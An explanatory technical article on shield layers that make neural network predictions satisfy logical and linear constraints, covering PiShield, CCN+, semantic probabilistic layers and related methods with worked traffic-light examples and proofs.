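# Shield layers that guarantee constraint satisfaction at inference time, and what such guarantees do and do not establish

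## What is a shield layer, and what problem does it solve?

A shield layer is a processing step at the output end of a neural network. If a prediction breaks a set of written rules, called constraints or requirements, the layer changes it to one that does not, so the final output obeys the rules for every possible input. The term comes from PiShield, a software package for the machine-learning library PyTorch. In *PiShield*, Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network that receives images from an autonomous vehicle and has four outputs: TrafficLight, Red, Yellow and Green. Drivers know that a traffic light shows a colour and never shows red and green together, but nothing in the design of a standard network prevents it from predicting both at once.

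This error occurs in practice. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows two predictions by the same video model for the same light, one frame apart. The first is a red traffic light, and the second is a traffic light that is both red and green. The footage comes from ROAD-R, a collection of 22 driving videos with 243 rules about which of 41 labels (pedestrian, bus, left pavement, braking and so on) can apply to the same object. Six video models, all among the best of their time, broke at least one rule in at least 89% of their predictions. In *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*, the doctoral thesis behind the dataset, Giunchiglia (2022) found that the RCGRU model broke the rules more often than the C2D model, even though it detected road events better.

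### Scores, rules and the allowed set

A network of this kind produces a score between 0 and 1 for each name, and a threshold, usually 0.5, turns each score into a yes or a no. The task is multi-label classification, in which any number of names may apply to one input, whereas in ordinary classification exactly one does. The simplest networks compute each score separately, using what *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) calls a fully independent layer. Once the network has extracted its features from the image, the score for Green does not depend on the score for Red. Suppose the four scores are 0.9 for TrafficLight, 0.7 for Red, 0.1 for Yellow and 0.6 for Green. Each score is plausible alone, but at a threshold of 0.5 they describe a traffic light that is both red and green. The prediction before any shield layer acts is called the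 raw output.

The rules refer to concepts, which are named properties of the input. A label is the final answer that people train and score a model on. In ROAD-R, the concepts and labels are the same, because annotators marked every concept in every video and the models train on all of them. They differ in a system whose training data record only that the car should stop, not whether the reason was a red light or a pedestrian.

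A rule must be written in a formal language before a program can enforce it. PiShield accepts two such languages, one of which is propositional logic, where each concept is a variable that is either true or false. A clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or", and it holds when at least one of its parts is true. A list of clauses that must all hold is a formula in conjunctive normal form, and any rule of propositional logic can be written this way. The traffic-light example needs four clauses. In the symbols below, T, R, Y and G stand for the four outputs, ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". The file numbers the outputs from zero.

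| In words | In symbols | In the requirements file |
|---|---|---|
| A traffic light has at least one of the three colours | ¬T ∨ R ∨ Y ∨ G | `not y_0 or y_1 or y_2 or y_3` |
| A traffic light is not both red and yellow | ¬T ∨ ¬R ∨ ¬Y | `not y_0 or not y_1 or not y_2` |
| A traffic light is not both red and green | ¬T ∨ ¬R ∨ ¬G | `not y_0 or not y_1 or not y_3` |
| A traffic light is not both yellow and green | ¬T ∨ ¬Y ∨ ¬G | `not y_0 or not y_2 or not y_3` |

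The raw output above breaks the clause about red and green and satisfies the other three. (British signals show red and amber together just before green, so the clause about red and yellow would be false there. A shield layer would enforce it all the same.)

The outputs that satisfy every constraint form the allowed set. Four yes-or-no outputs have 16 combinations, and the four clauses allow 11 of them. Three of these have a traffic light with exactly one colour, as expected. The other eight are all the combinations with TrafficLight off, since every clause begins with "not TrafficLight" and so holds automatically. "No traffic light, red, green" is therefore allowed, and so is everything off, regardless of what is in the image. A layer could satisfy all four clauses just by turning TrafficLight off. ROAD-R is stricter because its rule against red and green together applies whether or not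 TrafficLight is on. Its 41 names have about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which Giunchiglia counts 4,985,868 that satisfy all 243 rules, or roughly one in 440,000.

The other language, linear inequalities, is for numerical outputs. Stoian and colleagues give the example of a network that generates artificial patient records for a clinical trial. A patient's maximum haemoglobin must be at least as high as the minimum, which is written in the file as `y_0 - y_1 >= 0`. Models can break even simple rules like this when nothing enforces them. For example, a person's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained separate models for each horizon from one to ten years on data from UK Biobank, a British health study. The predicted risk fell at some point as the horizon lengthened for about 20% of patients when the models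 used logistic regression or random forests, and for over 99% when they used neural networks or XGBoost, a decision-tree method.

### Penalties, layers, proofs and tests

Soft enforcement trains the network to follow the rules by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. One widely used penalty, the semantic loss, treats the scores as independent probabilities, adds up the probability of every allowed output, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. For the four scores above, the allowed outputs have a total probability of 0.48, which gives a penalty of about 0.73. The penalty would be zero if the network put all its probability on allowed outputs, so reducing it shifts probability toward them.

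Penalties do not guarantee that the network will follow the rules. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) points out that training trades off fit to the data against fit to the rules, and concludes that penalties do not suit safety-critical uses. Even a network that broke no rule on its training images could break one on a new image, because nothing checks its output after training. Ahmed and colleagues give an example in which a network trained with the semantic loss to find routes on maps from the game Warcraft still marks squares that do not join up into a path. Researchers continue to work on penalties, partly because the rules can stand in for annotated data. *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (Lucile Dierckx, Alexandre Dubray and Siegfried Nijssen, AIhub, 2026) starts from the same example of a red-and-green light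 and describes a way to keep the training signal reliable when the rules are too complex to evaluate exactly. Its stated aim is to make the network more consistent with the rules, which does not mean the network cannot break them.

Hard enforcement makes violation impossible. It builds the rules into the computation that produces the output, either by replacing forbidden outputs with allowed ones or by using a design that can produce only allowed outputs. Adding a final layer does not guarantee this by itself. Ahmed and colleagues compare three penalty methods and five layers on consistency, which requires that no input can lead to a forbidden output. All three penalty methods fail, and so do two of the layers, including the fully independent one.

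Engineers in aviation and car-making have to show a certification authority that their products meet its requirements. Most research on giving similar assurance for neural networks has gone into verification and testing. Verification means trying to prove that a finished network has a given property, or finding a counterexample. Testing means running the network on many cases to look for failures. Giunchiglia objects that verification techniques typically do not scale to large networks, and that testing can never show that a network is free of bugs. The thesis proposes building the constraints into the network instead. The network's size is then no obstacle, because the proof doesn't depend on the network's internals. It only has to show that the shield layer returns an allowed output whatever numbers it receives.

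When a verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer still has to retrain the network, whereas a shield layer repairs the faulty output. But a verifier can check a wider range of properties, including those that relate outputs to inputs, such as whether the answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. The constraints in a PiShield file apply only to outputs, so an output can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about the image.

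### Using PiShield

A PiShield user builds a shield layer by passing the function `build_shield_layer` the number of outputs and the location of a text file with one requirement per line. The resulting layer accepts an array of predictions and returns an array of the same size that satisfies those requirements. PiShield's package page uses the name `build_pishield_layer` instead, so code copied from the paper may need adjusting. The page includes an example with three outputs, where the constraints fix the first at exactly 3, keep the second no higher than the first, and keep the sum of the first and third at or below zero. Given the raw output (−5, −2, −1), the layer returns (3, −2, −3). The second number already met its constraint, so it doesn't change, while the third drops from −1 to −3 to offset the increase in the first.

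The layer can be added either to a trained network at inference or before training starts. At inference, it sits outside the network and corrects the predictions as they come out. Stoian and colleagues intend this for people who have restricted access to a model, and Giunchiglia mentions companies that want an existing model, possibly a black box, to comply with requirements without modifying it. To include the layer in training, developers attach it directly after the network's own output layer. Training then measures the error on the corrected output, so the network can adapt to the corrections and learn from the rules, which it does not do when the layer is added only at inference. The guarantee is the same in both cases because it comes from the layer, so a network trained with a shield loses the guarantee if the shield is later removed.

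### Where the idea comes from

Neural models whose outputs are guaranteed to satisfy constraints existed before PiShield. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in their survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, mention one from 2014 that handled hierarchies of image classes and exclusions between them. The work that led to PiShield began with C-HMCNN, which Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz designed for hierarchies alone in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020). Its layer raises the score of a general class to at least the score of every class beneath it, so that a medical image cannot count as "stomach" without counting as "gastrointestinal system". In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), they extended the layer to rules with several conditions, some of them negative, and called the result CCN. In 2022, Hoernle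 and colleagues published MultiplexNet, which handles combinations of logic and linear arithmetic by giving the network a separate output transformation for each alternative way of satisfying the rules. The same year, Ahmed and colleagues published the semantic probabilistic layer, which assigns probability zero to every forbidden output. In 2024, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues extended the CCN approach to all of propositional logic in *CCN+*, and PiShield made layers for propositional rules and for linear inequalities available in one package.

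The word "shield" has a separate history. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) used it for a small component that corrects the output of a hardware design too complex to verify. Its example is also a traffic light controller, which must never give green to both roads at a crossing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An action shield blocks or replaces an action that could lead to a breach of a safety rule, and research on such shields continues, for example in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). To keep a car from going over a cliff, an action shield has to slow the car long before the edge, so it needs a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. PiShield's layer needs no such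 model because it compares one output at a time with a fixed list of rules.

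## How does a shield layer correct outputs that break logical rules?

There is usually more than one way to repair a broken rule. If a network predicts "stomach" without "gastrointestinal system", a layer can add the general class or remove the specific one. If the network predicts a traffic light that is both red and green, a layer can remove either colour or the traffic light itself. A shield layer therefore needs a procedure that turns any raw output into an allowed one, and a convention for choosing among the allowed outputs. C-HMCNN, CCN and CCN+, the designs that led to PiShield, accept increasingly general rules. The convention is fixed in C-HMCNN, but in CCN+ it depends on a setting that can decide whether the final output is a red light or a green one.

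### Hierarchies

C-HMCNN handles rules of the form "A1 implies A", where A1 is a subclass of A. Its layer keeps the raw score of A1 and gives A the higher of the two raw scores. If the network gives "stomach" 0.8 and "gastrointestinal system" 0.3, both end up at 0.8. In a hierarchy with many levels, the final score of a class is the maximum of its own raw score and those of all its descendants.

To see why this works, suppose B is a subclass of A. Every subclass of B is also a subclass of A, so the maximum for A includes all the scores in the maximum for B, and possibly more. The final score of A is therefore at least as high as that of B, so A passes any threshold that B passes.

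Some earlier systems enforced the same rule in the opposite direction, by lowering the subclass score to min(h(A1), h(A)). This also prevents violations, but it spreads different errors. When C-HMCNN's network wrongly gives "stomach" a high score on a chest image, the layer also raises the score for "gastrointestinal system", which creates a second false positive. If the layer lowered the subclass score instead, a mistakenly low score for the general class would pull down a correct high score for the specific one.

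### Why the training loss has to change

A network trained with the layer in place needs a different loss function. In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz show why with a two-class example. It could describe an image of the intestine, where the gastrointestinal system is present and the stomach is not. The raw scores are 0.3 for "stomach" and 0.1 for "gastrointestinal system", and the layer outputs 0.3 for both.

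Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for this kind of task, adds −ln(s) for each class that is present and −ln(1 − s) for each class that is absent, where s is the class's final score. Here the final score of the general class comes from the raw score for "stomach", so the loss is −ln(0.3) − ln(1 − 0.3) and doesn't depend on the raw score for "gastrointestinal system". Its derivative is about −1.9 with respect to the "stomach" score and zero with respect to the other. Training moves each score against its derivative, so it would wrongly raise "stomach" and leave "gastrointestinal system" at 0.1.

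C-HMCNN's loss corrects this by using the true labels, which are available during training. When a class is present, the loss multiplies each subclass's raw score by 1 if that subclass is also present and by 0 if it is absent, then takes the maximum. Here the "stomach" score is multiplied by 0, so the maximum is 0.1. The derivative becomes about 1.4 for "stomach", so training lowers that score, and −10 for "gastrointestinal system", so training raises that one. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that the derivative never has the wrong sign for any class or data point.

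The fault in the standard loss gets worse as hierarchies get deeper. Suppose a class is absent, its n superclasses are all present, and its raw score is higher than any of theirs. Standard cross-entropy lowers that score only if it is already above n/(n + 1). The cut-off is 0.5 with one superclass but about 0.91 with ten, so with ten, training would raise a wrong score of 0.8.

With the modified loss, the network can learn when to rely on the rule. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz trained a network with four hidden neurons on points in a square. Class A1 was a small rectangle, and class A was that rectangle together with a larger one. When the small rectangle lay inside the larger one, the network learned A directly, and the layer never took A's score from A1. When the rectangles were apart, the layer took A's score from A1 at every point in A1, so the network only had to learn the larger rectangle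 for A. When they partly overlapped, the layer did this at 85% of the points in A1.

Giunchiglia objects to treating the layer as post-processing separate from the rest of the system. The objection is about what the network learns, not the guarantee.

### Rules with several conditions

CCN accepts rules with any number of conditions, some of which can be negated. For example, if an image shows the abdomen but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, it shows the lower abdomen. The conditions are called the body of the rule, and the class that follows from them is called the head.

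CCN scores the body of a rule as the minimum over its conditions, using 1 − v for the negation of a class with score v. The head then gets the higher of its own score and the body's. For example, suppose the classes are Abdomen, Upper and Lower, and the rules are that Upper implies Abdomen, Lower implies Abdomen, and Abdomen without Upper implies Lower. The raw scores are 0.6 for Abdomen, 0.2 for Upper and 0.3 for Lower, so the network has predicted an abdomen with no parts. The body of the third rule scores min(0.6, 1 − 0.2) = 0.6, which raises Lower from 0.3 to 0.6. The other two scores don't change.

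If this image shows the upper abdomen, the final score for Lower is wrong, and it came from the score for Abdomen. Training with standard cross-entropy would therefore lower the score for Abdomen, even though that label is correct. CCN's loss instead raises the scores for both Abdomen and Upper, and it raises Upper more strongly because Upper's low score triggered the rule.

The guarantee also depends on the threshold, because computing the negation of a score v as 1 − v only works at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, for example, a score of 0.4 and its negation, 0.6, both count as a yes. For other thresholds, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz replace 1 − v with a function made of two straight segments that meet at the threshold, so that a score and its negation always fall on opposite sides. Changing the threshold without changing this function breaks the guarantee.

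A score of exactly 0.5 can leave a rule broken even at the right threshold. In the article, a class counts as predicted only when its score is greater than the threshold. If Abdomen has 0.9, Upper has 0.5 and Lower has 0.1, the rule raises Lower only to 0.5, so neither part counts as predicted and the rule is broken. The article's theorem doesn't account for this case. Exact ties should be rare, but an implementation meant to guarantee compliance for every input has to move such scores slightly above or below 0.5 before it applies the rules.

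The layer must also calculate scores in the right order. A rule for Lower that uses "not Upper" depends on the final score of Upper, so the layer must finish Upper before Lower. An order that works for every class exists when the rules are stratified. This means that if an arrow is drawn from each condition to the head of its rule, no loop of arrows passes through a negated condition. The layer can then sort the classes into groups, called strata, and process them in turn, so that any class it needs to negate already has its final score. Loops without negation are allowed. If A1 implies A2 and A2 implies A1, both classes get the higher of the two scores.

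The rules "no pedestrian implies vehicle" and "no vehicle implies pedestrian" are not stratified together, because each rule's conclusion depends on the negation of the other's. If the network predicts neither class and the layer applies both rules to the raw scores at once, it adds both classes, although one would have been enough. For rules like these, there may be several minimal repairs or none of the kind CCN searches for, and determining which is the case can take exponential time.

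Let H be the set of classes that the network predicts and M the set after CCN's layer corrects it. For stratified rules, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that M is the only set with the following properties. It contains H and satisfies the rules, every class it adds to H follows from a chain of rules that starts in H, and no smaller set containing H satisfies the rules. Finding M takes time proportional to the number of constraints.

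This uniqueness depends partly on how people write the rules. "No pedestrian implies vehicle" and "no vehicle implies pedestrian" are logically equivalent, since both require at least one of the two to be present. If the network predicts neither, CCN adds a vehicle when the rule file contains only the first wording and a pedestrian when it contains only the second. Both repairs are as small as possible, so the author of the file chooses between them, perhaps without noticing, by deciding which class to put in the rule's head.

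CCN can only add classes, but many rules require removing one. Stoian and colleagues show a driving model that places a pedestrian on the left and right pavements at the same time. The clause that forbids this is "not left pavement or not right pavement", and adding classes cannot make it true. Three of the four traffic-light clauses have the same form.

### Arbitrary clauses

CCN+, by Giunchiglia and colleagues, removes this limit. Its rules can have negated heads, so they can turn a class off as well as on. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, describe the layer as having a compile phase, which prepares the rules once, in advance, and an apply phase, which uses them on every prediction.

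Compilation starts from a fixed order of the outputs. Each clause becomes a rule whose head is the clause's last output in that order. For example, if the order is Bus, Pedestrian, Vehicle, the clauses "not Bus or Vehicle" and "not Pedestrian or not Vehicle" become the rules "Bus implies Vehicle" and "Pedestrian implies not Vehicle". The layer finalizes the outputs in the same order, so when it reaches a rule's head, it already has final scores for every output in the rule's body.

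These two rules are not enough. If the network predicts both a bus and a pedestrian for the same object, the layer will accept both labels and then have to turn Vehicle both on and off. The compile phase prevents this by pairing each rule that turns Vehicle on with each rule that turns it off, joining the two clauses, and deleting Vehicle from the result. Logicians call this step resolution. Here it produces "not Bus or not Pedestrian", which becomes the rule "Bus implies not Pedestrian". The layer now removes the Pedestrian label before it reaches Vehicle.

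The compiler repeats the same step for each output, working backward from the last in the order. Let Π(i) be the set of rules in force when the layer settles output i. For the last output, Π(i) is the full list of rules obtained from the clauses. To get Π(i − 1), the compiler removes every rule in Π(i) with output i in its head and adds every rule that resolution derives from pairs of the removed rules. Π(i − 1) then involves only the first i − 1 outputs but keeps what the removed rules implied about them.

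In the apply phase, the layer adjusts each score in turn to satisfy the rules for that output. One way to write the adjustment, using CCN's arithmetic, is with a floor and a ceiling. Each rule that turns output i on has a body value b, the minimum over its conditions, and the floor L is the highest of these values. Each rule that turns output i off allows a score of at most 1 − b, and the ceiling U is the lowest of these limits. The final score is

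s(i) = min(max(h(i), L), U),

with L = 0 if there are no rules of the first kind and U = 1 if there are none of the second. Suppose the raw scores are 0.8 for Bus, 0.6 for Pedestrian and 0.4 for Vehicle. Bus has no rules and stays at 0.8. Pedestrian has a ceiling of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and drops to 0.2. Vehicle has a floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it rises to 0.8.

Like the earlier designs, CCN+ comes with its own training loss, an adapted version of binary cross-entropy.

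### Why the result always satisfies the clauses

The proof is by induction on the order of the outputs, and it shows that once the layer has settled output i, the yes-or-no decisions so far satisfy every rule in Π(i). Suppose this holds for i − 1. The rules in Π(i) that do not have output i in their heads are also in Π(i − 1), so they already hold. The layer could fail to satisfy the remaining rules only if one rule with a true body required output i to be on while another with a true body required it to be off. But the compiler has resolved that pair into a clause in Π(i − 1) that requires at least one condition in the two bodies to be false. This clause holds by assumption, so the two bodies cannot both be true.

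At most one of the two demands can therefore apply, and the formula meets it. If the body of some "on" rule is true, its value is above 0.5, so the floor is above 0.5. No "off" rule has a true body, so the ceiling is above 0.5 too, and the final score must be as well. The mirror image of this argument covers a true "off" rule. If no body is true, the floor is below 0.5 and the ceiling above it. The score may move, but it stays on its original side. After the last output, Π(i) is the original list of clauses, and they all hold. (Exact ties at 0.5 need the same treatment as in CCN.)

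The argument depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls. A different formula for the apply phase would give the same yes-or-no output, as long as it moved a score across 0.5 exactly when a rule required it. The argument also requires constraints that can all be satisfied together. If they contradict each other, resolution eventually derives an empty clause, which no output can satisfy, so compilation reveals the contradiction before the layer processes any input.

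### The cost of compilation

Compiling CCN+ can take a lot of computation. If p rules turn an output on and q rules turn it off, eliminating that output removes p + q rules and adds up to p × q new ones. With 50 of each, 100 rules could be replaced by as many as 2,500. Many of the new rules may be duplicates, or may be always true because they contain both a class and its negation, but in the worst case the list grows exponentially with the number of outputs.

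The order of the variables can greatly affect the number of clauses. For example, requiring an even number of 20 switches to be on takes 79 clauses if 20 running totals each record whether the number of switches on so far is odd. If the order lists all the switches before the totals, the compiler eliminates the totals first and produces 524,288 clauses about the switches alone. If the order alternates between each switch and its total, the number of clauses never grows.

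Ordinary requirements are much simpler. Buleshnyi and colleagues describe the ROAD-R rules as typically stating that one label includes or excludes another. They tested CCN+ with random sets of up to 60 three-part clauses over 15 outputs, on a laptop without a graphics processor, and each experiment took under six hours, including 25 repetitions. They ordered the outputs so that those appearing in the most clauses came first. This also tends to reduce the computation needed for compilation, because the compiler starts with the last outputs, which have few rules to combine. Each prediction must pass through all the compiled rules, so a list that grows during compilation also slows the layer at inference time.

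### The traffic light under three orders

The order has another effect in the traffic-light example. The raw scores are now 0.9 for TrafficLight, 0.7 for Red, 0.6 for Green and 0.2 for Yellow, whose score is slightly higher than before. They still break only the clause about red and green.

With the order TrafficLight, Red, Yellow, Green, the clauses become four rules:

- TrafficLight and Red imply not Yellow.
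- TrafficLight, not Red and not Yellow imply Green.
- TrafficLight and Red imply not Green.
- TrafficLight and Yellow imply not Green.

Resolving the rules for Green produces only clauses that contain both a colour and its negation, which the compiler can drop. TrafficLight and Red have no rules, so they stay at 0.9 and 0.7. Yellow stays at 0.2, below its ceiling of 1 − min(0.9, 0.7) = 0.3. Green has a floor of min(0.9, 0.3, 0.8) = 0.3 and two ceilings, 1 − min(0.9, 0.7) = 0.3 and 1 − min(0.9, 0.2) = 0.8. The lower ceiling applies, so Green falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the final output is a red traffic light.

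Swapping Red and Green in the order also swaps them in the rules. Green now stays at 0.6, and Red can be at most 1 − min(0.9, 0.6) = 0.4. The final output is a green traffic light.

With the order Green, Yellow, Red, TrafficLight, every clause becomes a rule that turns TrafficLight off. No rule changes the three colours, so they keep their raw scores. The rule for Red and Green caps TrafficLight at 1 − min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.4, the lowest cap from any rule. TrafficLight drops from 0.9 to 0.4, and the output is red and green with no traffic light.

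| Order | TrafficLight | Red | Yellow | Green | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Traffic light, red and green |
| TrafficLight, Red, Yellow, Green | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Traffic light, red |
| TrafficLight, Green, Yellow, Red | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Traffic light, green |
| Green, Yellow, Red, TrafficLight | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Red and green, no traffic light |

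All three corrected outputs satisfy all four clauses. The threshold has to stay at 0.5, because at 0.25 the corrected light in the second row would be red and green again. The output in the last row is absurd, but it breaks no rule in the file. ROAD-R's stricter rule against red and green together would exclude it, and the same order would then produce a green traffic light.

The four outputs can be ordered in 24 ways. For these raw scores, the layer turns off whichever of TrafficLight, Red and Green comes last, so there are only three possible results, each produced by eight of the orders.

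More generally, CCN+ keeps the raw decision for the first output if any allowed combination of outputs agrees with it. It then does the same for each later output, given the decisions already made. The network's confidence affects these decisions only through whether each score is above or below 0.5. Suppose the order puts Green before Red, and the raw scores are 0.51 for Green and 0.99 for Red, with the other two as before. Green stays at 0.51, which caps Red at 0.49, and the final output is a green light. The layer can also make more changes than it needs to. If the network predicts a traffic light with all three colours, an order that starts with TrafficLight and Red removes two colours, but an order that ends with TrafficLight changes only that one output.

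Users can set the order. PiShield's description page, *A NeSy Framework for Learning with Requirements*, includes an example file for linear inequalities that opens with the line `ordering y_0 y_1 y_2`. For a car, it would make sense to put Red ahead of Green, so that a contradictory prediction becomes a red light. An automatic ordering may not do this. In the traffic-light file, TrafficLight appears in four clauses and each colour in three, so ordering by number of clauses would put TrafficLight first, and the choice between red and green would depend on how the program breaks ties.

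## How can a layer choose among allowed outputs by probability or by distance?

CCN+ decides the outputs one at a time and uses only whether each score is above or below 0.5. Other methods compare complete outputs and look for the allowed output that is most probable given the network's scores, or the one that changes the fewest of the network's decisions.

### Conditioning on the constraints

The probabilistic approach needs a distribution over complete outputs, which gives a probability to every combination of yes and no. Conditioning this distribution on the constraints means setting the probability of every forbidden output to zero and dividing the rest by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1 again. The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed and colleagues uses the formula

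p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ q(y | x) · c(x, y).

Here x is the input, y is a complete output, and q is the network's own distribution. The factor c is 1 if y is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden, and the sum runs over all outputs. A forbidden output therefore has probability zero whatever q is. The formula fails only if Z is zero. If the rules can be satisfied, Z is positive as long as every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, but a program that rounds scores to exactly 0 or 1 has to guard against a zero Z.

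In the traffic-light example, the raw scores are 0.9 for TrafficLight, 0.7 for Red, 0.2 for Yellow and 0.6 for Green. If the labels are independent, the probability of a red traffic light is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.202. The probabilities of the allowed outputs add up to Z = 0.453.

| Output | Before conditioning | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, red | 0.202 | 0.445 |
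| Traffic light, green | 0.130 | 0.286 |
| Traffic light, yellow | 0.022 | 0.048 |
| No traffic light (eight outputs) | 0.100 | 0.221 |
| Forbidden (five outputs) | 0.547 | 0 |

The most probable allowed output is a red traffic light, and the calculation uses no ordering of the variables. The size of each score now matters. With scores of 0.99 for Red and 0.51 for Green, a red light is about 95 times as probable as a green one.

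Conditioning also raises the probability that there is no traffic light from 0.10 to 0.22. This happens because the four rules, which describe what a traffic light looks like, exclude most of the probability that the network gave to outputs with a traffic light and none of what it gave to outputs without one.

The guarantee covers complete outputs, so a program that needs definite answers should take the most probable output or sample one from the distribution. It should not apply a threshold to each concept's conditioned probability separately. Suppose TrafficLight has a raw score of 0.9 and each of the three colours has 0.5. After conditioning, these become 0.77 and 0.37 respectively, so a threshold of 0.5 would give a traffic light with no colour, which the rules forbid.

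Ahmed and colleagues do not require independent scores. For example, their q can be a weighted mixture of several independent models, which can represent labels that tend to occur together.

### Computing the total with a circuit

Adding up the allowed outputs one by one is easy with four concepts, but ROAD-R has almost five million allowed outputs for every prediction. A circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, can often get the same total with far less work. For the traffic light, writing each score as its initial, it computes

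Z = (1 − T) + T × [R(1 − Y)(1 − G) + (1 − R)Y(1 − G) + (1 − R)(1 − Y)G].

The bracket comes to 0.392, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.392 = 0.453.

This expression is the formula "no traffic light, or a traffic light with exactly one colour", with multiplication in place of "and" and addition in place of "or". The substitution works only if parts joined by "and" share no variables (decomposability) and parts joined by "or" are never true together (determinism). The four original clauses all contain TrafficLight, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong total, 0.443. Knowledge compilation rewrites a formula into a form with both properties.

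The semantic probabilistic layer compiles the rules into one circuit and represents q as another. If the two circuits split up the variables in compatible ways, the layer can compute Z in time proportional to the product of their sizes. Finding the most probable output takes the same time if both circuits are also deterministic. Otherwise, Ahmed and colleagues approximate the search by replacing sums with maxima. The approximation can miss the most probable output, but it still returns an allowed one because it only follows branches with non-zero probability.

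DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules, computes the same kind of total. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) apply it to a task where a network reads two handwritten digits and the program adds them. To find the probability that the sum is 1, DeepProbLog selects the rules that could give this answer and runs the network on both images. It then rewrites the rules as a propositional formula, compiles the formula, and turns the result into an arithmetic circuit. If the network gives the first image 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1", the circuit returns 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

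This is Z for the constraint "the digits add up to 1". DeepProbLog reports it as the probability of the answer and does not use it to correct the digits. Dividing the probability of each allowed pair by Z would give the conditioned distribution, in which (0, 1) has a probability of 0.96 and (1, 0) has 0.04. During training, DeepProbLog raises the probability of the correct sum, so the network can learn from sums without a label for either digit, which is a form of distant supervision.

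### The cost of counting

Computing Z is called weighted model counting. The unweighted version asks how many assignments satisfy a formula. It is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) explains that the weighted version is #P-hard because it generalizes the unweighted one. Compiling the formula into a circuit moves most of the work to a single step before the layer is in use. Each later evaluation takes little computation relative to the circuit's size, but *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that the circuit can be exponentially large.

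A 9 × 9 Sudoku board has 9^81 possible fillings, of which about 6.67 × 10^21 are valid, and its rules break down into 810 requirements that two cells differ. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no existing exact compiler can turn these rules into a circuit of manageable size in reasonable time. The paper compares ways to approximate the total. The most common is to treat the rules as independent and multiply their probabilities. This was off by only 0.01 for the traffic light, but the error can be arbitrarily large when rules share variables. The paper's own method stores the rules as chains of small matrices, called tensor trains, and compresses the chains as it combines them. Its estimates are orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods.

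A layer can keep its guarantee even when it uses an approximation. If only Z is inexact, the probabilities no longer add up to exactly 1, but forbidden outputs still have probability zero. If the approximation replaces c with numbers close to 0 and 1, as compressed tensor trains can, a forbidden output may get a small positive probability, and the layer then needs a separate exact check.

### The same total as a penalty

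The semantic loss, the penalty used in soft enforcement, is the negative logarithm of Z for independent scores. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it, up to a constant factor, as

L = −log Σ Π p(i) Π (1 − p(i)).

The sum runs over the allowed outputs. For each one, the first product covers the concepts that are on and the second covers those that are off. Here p(i) is the score for concept i. In the traffic-light example, the penalty is −ln 0.453, or about 0.79. Logically equivalent formulas give the same penalty, so unlike in CCN, the wording of the rules doesn't matter.

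At these values, reducing the penalty lowers all four scores, including the one for TrafficLight, because removing the TrafficLight label is one way to satisfy the rules. If the image contains a traffic light, only the ordinary loss, which uses the true labels, pushes that score back up.

Because this is only a penalty, it no longer guarantees that the final answer is allowed, even when Z is fairly large. If two concepts exclude each other and both score 0.6, Z is 0.64, but a threshold of 0.5 still turns both on.

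Xu and colleagues tested the loss on two tasks with complicated rules: finding the shortest route through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing, and predicting how people rank types of sushi. Valid routes rose from 7% to 70% of predictions, and valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%. When Ahmed and colleagues ran the semantic probabilistic layer on the same tasks, every prediction was valid, as the construction guarantees.

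### One branch for each way to satisfy the rules

MultiplexNet avoids counting by listing the ways to satisfy the rules. The rules must be in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each consisting of conditions joined by "and". The traffic-light rules have four alternatives: no traffic light, or a traffic light that is only red, only yellow or only green. The network has an output branch for each alternative that can only produce results satisfying it.

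Hoernle and colleagues illustrate the construction with a single number x that must be at least 2 or at most −2. Let r be the raw output and g a function that is never negative, such as g(r) = ln(1 + e^r). One branch returns g(r) + 2 and the other returns −g(−r) − 2. For r = 0.5, the results are about 2.97 and −2.47, both of which are allowed. The branches also change values that were already allowed, and the first turns a raw output of 3 into about 5.05. The network therefore has to train with the branches in place, because adding them to an already trained network would spoil correct predictions.

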